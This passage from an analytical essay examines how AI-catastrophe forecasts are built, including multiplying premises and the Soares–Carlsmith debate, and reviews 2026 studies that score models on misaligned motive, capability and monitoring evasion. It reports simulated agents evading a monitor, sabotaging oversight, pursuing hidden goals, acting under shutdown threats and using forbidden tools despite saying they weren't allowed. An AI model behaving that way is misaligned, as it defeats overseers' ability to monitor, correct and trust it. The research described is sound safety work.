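His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. One reader who defended the criticism noted that Kaufman had multiplied about 30 probabilities, and that the early ones gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, cryonics had probably become large and successful, which would make most of the later problems less likely. Adjusting 30 estimates for this would be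 very hard.

Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), calling what Yudkowsky describes "a way to screw up predictive modeling". Other readers thought the criticism of Kaufman was unfair. One complained that the name leads people to dismiss any argument with several stages without finding a mistake in it. Another, who had taken part in a large forecasting project, recalled that its best forecasters multiplied stages all the time. These objections are sound, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics and all three errors Yudkowsky describes come from the numbers people choose or the stages they list.

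Listing alternative routes can mislead in the same way as listing stages. If someone lists ten independent routes to power and cautiously gives each a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 89%. A forecaster can therefore push the estimate down or up by choosing to describe the premise as a list of requirements or a list of routes.

### Soares and Carlsmith on long arguments

Soares applied this criticism to Carlsmith's report. He argued that someone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, so an argument with *n* premises tends towards a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. Six premises give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of premises.

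He then tested himself. His probabilities for Carlsmith's three-premise version gave a 77% chance of catastrophe. He guessed that the six-premise version would give a lower figure, quickly chose numbers for each premise, and got 69%. The fallacy lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was looking out for it.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against the problem in an appendix, which gives the three-premise version and also restates both arguments positively, as reasons to expect that things will go well. He gives a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070, a 20% chance that there won't be strong incentives to build them if they are feasible, and so on, which makes the chance of avoiding catastrophe about 95%. He found the exercise somewhat helpful but doubted that it removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in the original six premises.

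Soares replied that the positive version didn't address his criticism at all. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe still requires all six premises to hold, so humanity is safe if any one of them fails. Soares suggested also writing an argument in which survival has several requirements. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, and multiply them to get only a 22.5% chance of survival.

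Carlsmith found the example helpful but objected that survival doesn't strictly depend on all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He thinks every argument has a true number of separate steps, and that a good formulation shows all of them and adds no others. For example, winning the lottery and shortly afterwards being struck by lightning while a shark eats you requires several unlikely things. In his view, the case for AI catastrophe has at least three separate claims: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it in time.

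His remedy for correlated premises is to add the factor they share as a premise. If Trump's chances at every stage depended on whether he was an unusually good campaigner, a forecaster should first estimate the probability that he was. For the four abilities, the forecaster would predict the general pace of progress, then estimate each ability's probability under fast, average and slow progress, as in the one-factor calculation. This is easier than estimating the probability of the fourth ability given the other three, because people have more practice imagining a fast decade for AI than a system with exactly three of the four abilities.

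The fallacy can't explain most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Going from three premises to six lowered Soares's estimate by eight points and Carlsmith's by almost nothing, while their estimates for the three-premise version were 72 points apart. Carlsmith attributes the gap to giving more weight than Soares does to hopeful answers on many separate questions, such as how easy alignment is and how quickly AI will improve. He did concede one specific correlation when considering whether disempowerment was more likely than his 40% estimate in a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage.

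### When splitting wrongly lowers an estimate

If a forecaster gives the capability premise 60% before splitting it, and then gives each of four necessary abilities 60%, her estimates are consistent only if she thinks the abilities always arrive together. To keep the premise at 60%, she would have to give each ability 88% if they were independent, 83% if their correlation were 0.5, and 76% if it were 0.8. If those figures seem too high to her, she has to decide whether her original 60% was too high or she is just uncomfortable with high probabilities.

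There is some evidence that multiplying separate estimates gives people lower figures than they intended. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, gave probabilities that multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave all six premises together a 1% chance of being true, but their median answers to the separate premises multiply to only about 0.2%. Part of that gap may be an artefact of multiplying medians, since the result can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products. Neither case shows whether the product or the overall estimate is closer to the truth.

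Splitting the premise into separate abilities sometimes improves an estimate by lowering it. Someone who gave the premise 60% because AI was getting better at coding may not have considered whether a system could follow a political situation for a year. The split makes her consider it, and if she concludes that this ability might be a decade behind, her estimate for a near date should fall.

The estimate will be too low if the list includes an ability that a dangerous system could do without. Persuasion is the most likely example, and removing it raises the illustrative estimate from 29% to 35% at a correlation of 0.5. Self-location, planning and world-model maintenance are harder to remove when the forecast is about a system acting alone. For those three, the more likely mistake is to multiply their probabilities without accounting for how closely the abilities depend on one another, especially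 planning and world-model maintenance.

A forecaster can check for that mistake by describing what could prevent the remaining ability from arriving. Suppose she gives planning only a 60% chance, assuming self-location, world-model maintenance and persuasion have all arrived. She should be able to say what would still prevent planning in the other 40%, such as a lack of training data for projects that last months. If her only reasons are that AI progress might slow or that the subject is uncertain, she has already counted them against the other three abilities, and her probability for planning should be higher.

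## Whether separate measurements combine into a prediction of dangerous behaviour

Any way of combining the four abilities depends on how many of them we assume a dangerous system needs. Researchers can't test that assumption by watching AI systems take power, but they can measure several properties of current models, combine the results into one score, and check whether it predicts how often the models misbehave in simulations.

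In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined separate measurements into a score for 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score predicted failures in simulations fairly well. It is much less clear which parts of the score made it predictive, or what the simulations imply about a real takeover.

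### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

Some criminological theories hold that people do harm when they have a motive, are able to act on it and face weak control. Huang and colleagues apply this idea to AI by dividing the risk of losing control of it into three factors, and those factors into 13 aspects.

| Factor | Aspects | Which of the four abilities it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, bias towards AI, sycophancy | None |
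| Harm-enabling capability | Autonomy; hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Long-horizon planning, as part of autonomy |
| Monitoring evasion | Situational awareness, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage of monitors | Self-location and persuasion |

World-model maintenance has no entry, and the persuasion tests use another AI system as the listener.

The researchers measured the aspects with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more risk. They averaged the scores within each factor and multiplied the three averages, so a model with 0.5 on every factor would get 0.125. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

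To test whether the score predicted dangerous behaviour, Huang and colleagues ran the models through 400 simulated cases, with 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. Depending on the scenario, an AI agent could extend its own capabilities without permission, undermine a rival agent, pursue a hidden goal, or work with other AI systems to get around restrictions. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and a monitor, GPT-4.1, didn't notice.

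Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, accounting for about 71% of the variation. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. When the researchers compared the 260 pairs of one model and one scenario, using only the aspects that each scenario involved, the correlation was 0.57, accounting for about 32% of the variation. Some of the drop is due to chance, because a model that fails half the time will typically fail 8 to 12 of 20 cases. Averaging over all the scenarios removes most of this noise.

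### Whether every factor is necessary

Multiplying the factors assumes all three are needed, since a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Addition would let a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. For example, a model with 0.9 for motive, 0.6 for capability and zero for evasion has the same average as a model with 0.5 on all three, but its product is zero.

Huang and colleagues don't report how well an average of the factors, or capability alone, would have predicted failures. They acknowledge that their method doesn't establish how the factors interact.

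The data might not distinguish multiplying the three factors from averaging them. A score of 0.06 corresponds to about 0.39 on each factor, and 0.17 to about 0.55, which suggests few of the models had a factor close to zero. If the factors vary independently and evenly between 0.3 and 0.6, their product and average have a correlation of 0.98, so the two methods would rank 13 models almost identically. If the factors varied from 0 to 1, the correlation would be 0.85, and the methods would be easier to tell apart.

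The definition of failure also favours multiplication, because a model that the monitor always caught would have a failure rate of zero, however much harm it did. Some of the evasion tasks are also very similar to the simulations. In the sabotage tasks, for example, an agent has to complete a risky task while interfering with a monitor. Tasks this similar can predict the simulation results well but reveal little about which underlying skills matter.

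Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) more directly tested a similar theory, that every factor must be present, in *AM-Bench*, using features of the situation instead of the model. They placed ten models in 35 simulated workplaces where an agent faced a threat, such as being shut down, and had an opportunity to misbehave. Then they removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses from five of the models. The last column is the rate with neither threat nor opportunity plus the separate effect of each.

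| Model | Both | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither | Both, if the effects simply add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 0.7 | 48.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 | 19.9 |

If misbehaviour required both a threat and an opportunity, removing either should have brought the rate close to zero. For most of these models it didn't, and adding the two effects gives a rough but reasonable prediction. This may be because agents found other opportunities after the researchers removed the planned one. A condition that looks necessary may have substitutes, just as hacking might replace persuasion in a takeover.

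Huang and colleagues' score assumes every factor is needed, but it doesn't require all four abilities, because they average the aspects within each factor. Suppose a model scores 0.7 for situational awareness, 0.5 each for deception and persuasion, and 0.2 each for hiding abilities and sabotage, giving it an evasion score of 0.42. If it lost all its situational awareness, its evasion score would fall to 0.28 and its overall score would fall by a third. If the score required situational awareness, the overall score would fall to zero. The correlation of 0.84 is therefore no evidence that a dangerous system needs all four abilities.

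### What capability scores miss

The case for measuring something besides capability is stronger. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 had comparatively low failure rates, while Gemini 3 Pro failed more often. They attribute this to a difference in monitoring evasion.

That difference seems to come mainly from propensity. Models scored 0.71 on average for situational awareness but only 0.18 for hiding their abilities and 0.21 for sabotage, so most could recognise their circumstances but few acted on that information. Despite its strong situational awareness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less likely than Gemini 3 Pro to take concrete steps against monitoring. This contrast between two models shows that capability can't explain everything, but not how much it does explain.

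*PropensityBench* separates propensity from ability more cleanly by giving the model the dangerous ability. In each scenario, an agent can try to complete its task with a safe tool or a forbidden one. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent receives increasingly urgent messages about deadlines, money or its own replacement. Since the forbidden tool works for any agent that calls it, using it depends more on choice than on skill.

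Across 12 models, the average share of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool rose from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% with it. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 used it in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%, so two highly rated models can behave very differently when they have the same dangerous tool. The correlation between safe behaviour and general ability, measured by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, was only about 0.10. With 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so there could still be a moderate relationship in either direction.

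A model that misbehaves in these scenarios wouldn't necessarily seek power. The agent could only finish its task by breaking the rules, so the test measures how readily it breaks them under pressure. Small changes in presentation also had a large effect. When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings about them, o4-mini's rate of misbehaviour rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

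*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) compares a combined prediction with its separate parts, which Huang and colleagues' paper does not. The researchers pushed models towards or away from four tendencies, such as avoiding risk and answering questions when unsure. Capabilities and tendencies together predicted the models' performance better than either did alone. These tendencies are much milder than power-seeking, but the result supports measuring tendencies as well as capabilities.

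Their method also differs from simple multiplication because it assumes that each task has an ideal range for a propensity, and that too much can be as bad for performance as too little. An investor, for example, can fail by being too cautious to buy anything or reckless enough to go bankrupt. The same might be true of seeking power, since a system that took every opportunity to gain it would probably alert people early. In Huang and colleagues' score, by contrast, a stronger motive always means more danger.

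Huang and colleagues also have some evidence that motive is a cause of failure. They trained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on examples that addressed its worst motives, and its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32% to 25%. Its average score on five general benchmarks barely changed, from 86.2 to 85.7, so the drop wasn't simply due to a loss of ability. Telling the monitor which evasion methods the original model was best at lowered the failure rate to 30% alone, and doing both lowered it to 22%. The predicted rate is 23.4% if the two reductions multiply and 23% if they add, so even this experiment can't distinguish multiplying from adding.

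Forecasters may not need to split propensity into many parts. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 behaviours related to alignment, such as honesty and resisting manipulation, and found that they share a general factor, much as scores on ability tests do. A forecaster might therefore need one or more estimates for ability but only one for propensity, instead of one for each of Huang and colleagues' five motives.

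### How good the underlying tests are

The tests behind a combined score limit how informative it can be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would generalise to real use. They then combined the judgements into a rating for each property.

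| Rating | Properties |
|---|---|
| Highly plausible | None |
| Weakly plausible | Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception |
| Speculative | Autonomous replication |
| Weakly implausible | Situational awareness |

These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" doesn't mean that a property is unlikely. None of the studies received the best mark for generalising to real use, and the reviewers suspect that no responsible experiment on the most dangerous properties could receive it.

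The rating for situational awareness seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' average of 0.71. This is partly because the reviewers assessed systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and leading models have since become better at recognising tests. The evidence was also mixed. Three of the six studies found evidence for situational awareness, and three, including the one with the best methods, found evidence against it. Stricter scoring would have changed the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring to "weakly plausible". No other property's rating changed direction with the scoring.

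But the reviewers' main objection, that a model may recognise familiar test material without understanding its own situation, still applies to newer models. One of Huang and colleagues' two situational awareness tasks adapts questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, whose validity the reviewers question. The 0.71 could therefore overstate how well models understand their circumstances.

Huang and colleagues' measures of motive have a different weakness, because all ten are question-and-answer tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that such answers don't show how a model would behave in real use. In *PropensityBench*, for example, models said in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool when asked, but many of them used it anyway. Huang and colleagues' motive tasks are less direct than that question, and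 several infer a tendency from the model's choices. But we can't tell whether the motive scores helped predict failures unless the researchers report how well each factor predicts them separately.

The reviewers didn't combine their eight ratings into an overall estimate because, they explain, no validated model specifies how the properties combine, and nobody has shown that the full set is sufficient for a loss of control. They also expect the properties to interact. For instance, a system might have to recognise that it is in a test before it can deliberately underperform. Huang and colleagues' score is a candidate for the missing model, but researchers would have to test it against alternatives to show that it is the right one.

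### Prediction, necessity and the size of the risk

An ability can be necessary for a takeover and still not help predict which models will misbehave. Houses need oxygen to burn, but oxygen doesn't help an insurer predict which houses will burn down, because every house contains it. Self-location may be becoming a similar case. If nearly all leading models have enough of it, differences in self-location will explain little about their failure rates, but a forecaster would still be wrong to drop it from the capability premise.

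In Huang and colleagues' tests, models' scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats were all between 0.58 and 0.74, while their scores for autonomy and hacking varied much more. Autonomy, which includes part of long-horizon planning, is therefore a better candidate for predicting differences in behaviour. The researchers could check this with their existing data by removing one aspect at a time from the combined score and seeing whether it became worse at predicting scenarios they hadn't used to choose the formula. If removing autonomy made the predictions much worse and removing persuasion made no difference, that would be a reason to forecast autonomy separately.

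Such an analysis would still concern simulated failures. A high correlation shows that the score ranks models in roughly the right order, but it doesn't measure the absolute level of risk. If every failure rate had been a thousand times lower, the correlation would still be 0.84. Some scenarios also encouraged the harmful act, and at least one set of instructions explicitly told the agent to carry it out, so failures in those scenarios may partly reflect obedience.

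*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) found that simulating ordinary use gave informative estimates of how often models misbehaved after release. Researchers could check those estimates because ordinary misbehaviour happens often enough to count. Huang and colleagues' 400 cases can't be checked this way, since there is no record of real takeovers to compare them with.

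The simulated failures are also much smaller than the events in Carlsmith's argument. An agent that gets one harmful act past GPT-4.1 hasn't kept control while people tried to take it back, or done a trillion dollars of damage. These results bear mainly on his power-seeking premise, since they show that some capable models will break rules and conceal it when a situation encourages them to. They give a forecaster very little reason to revise her estimate that such behaviour would grow until it disempowered humanity.
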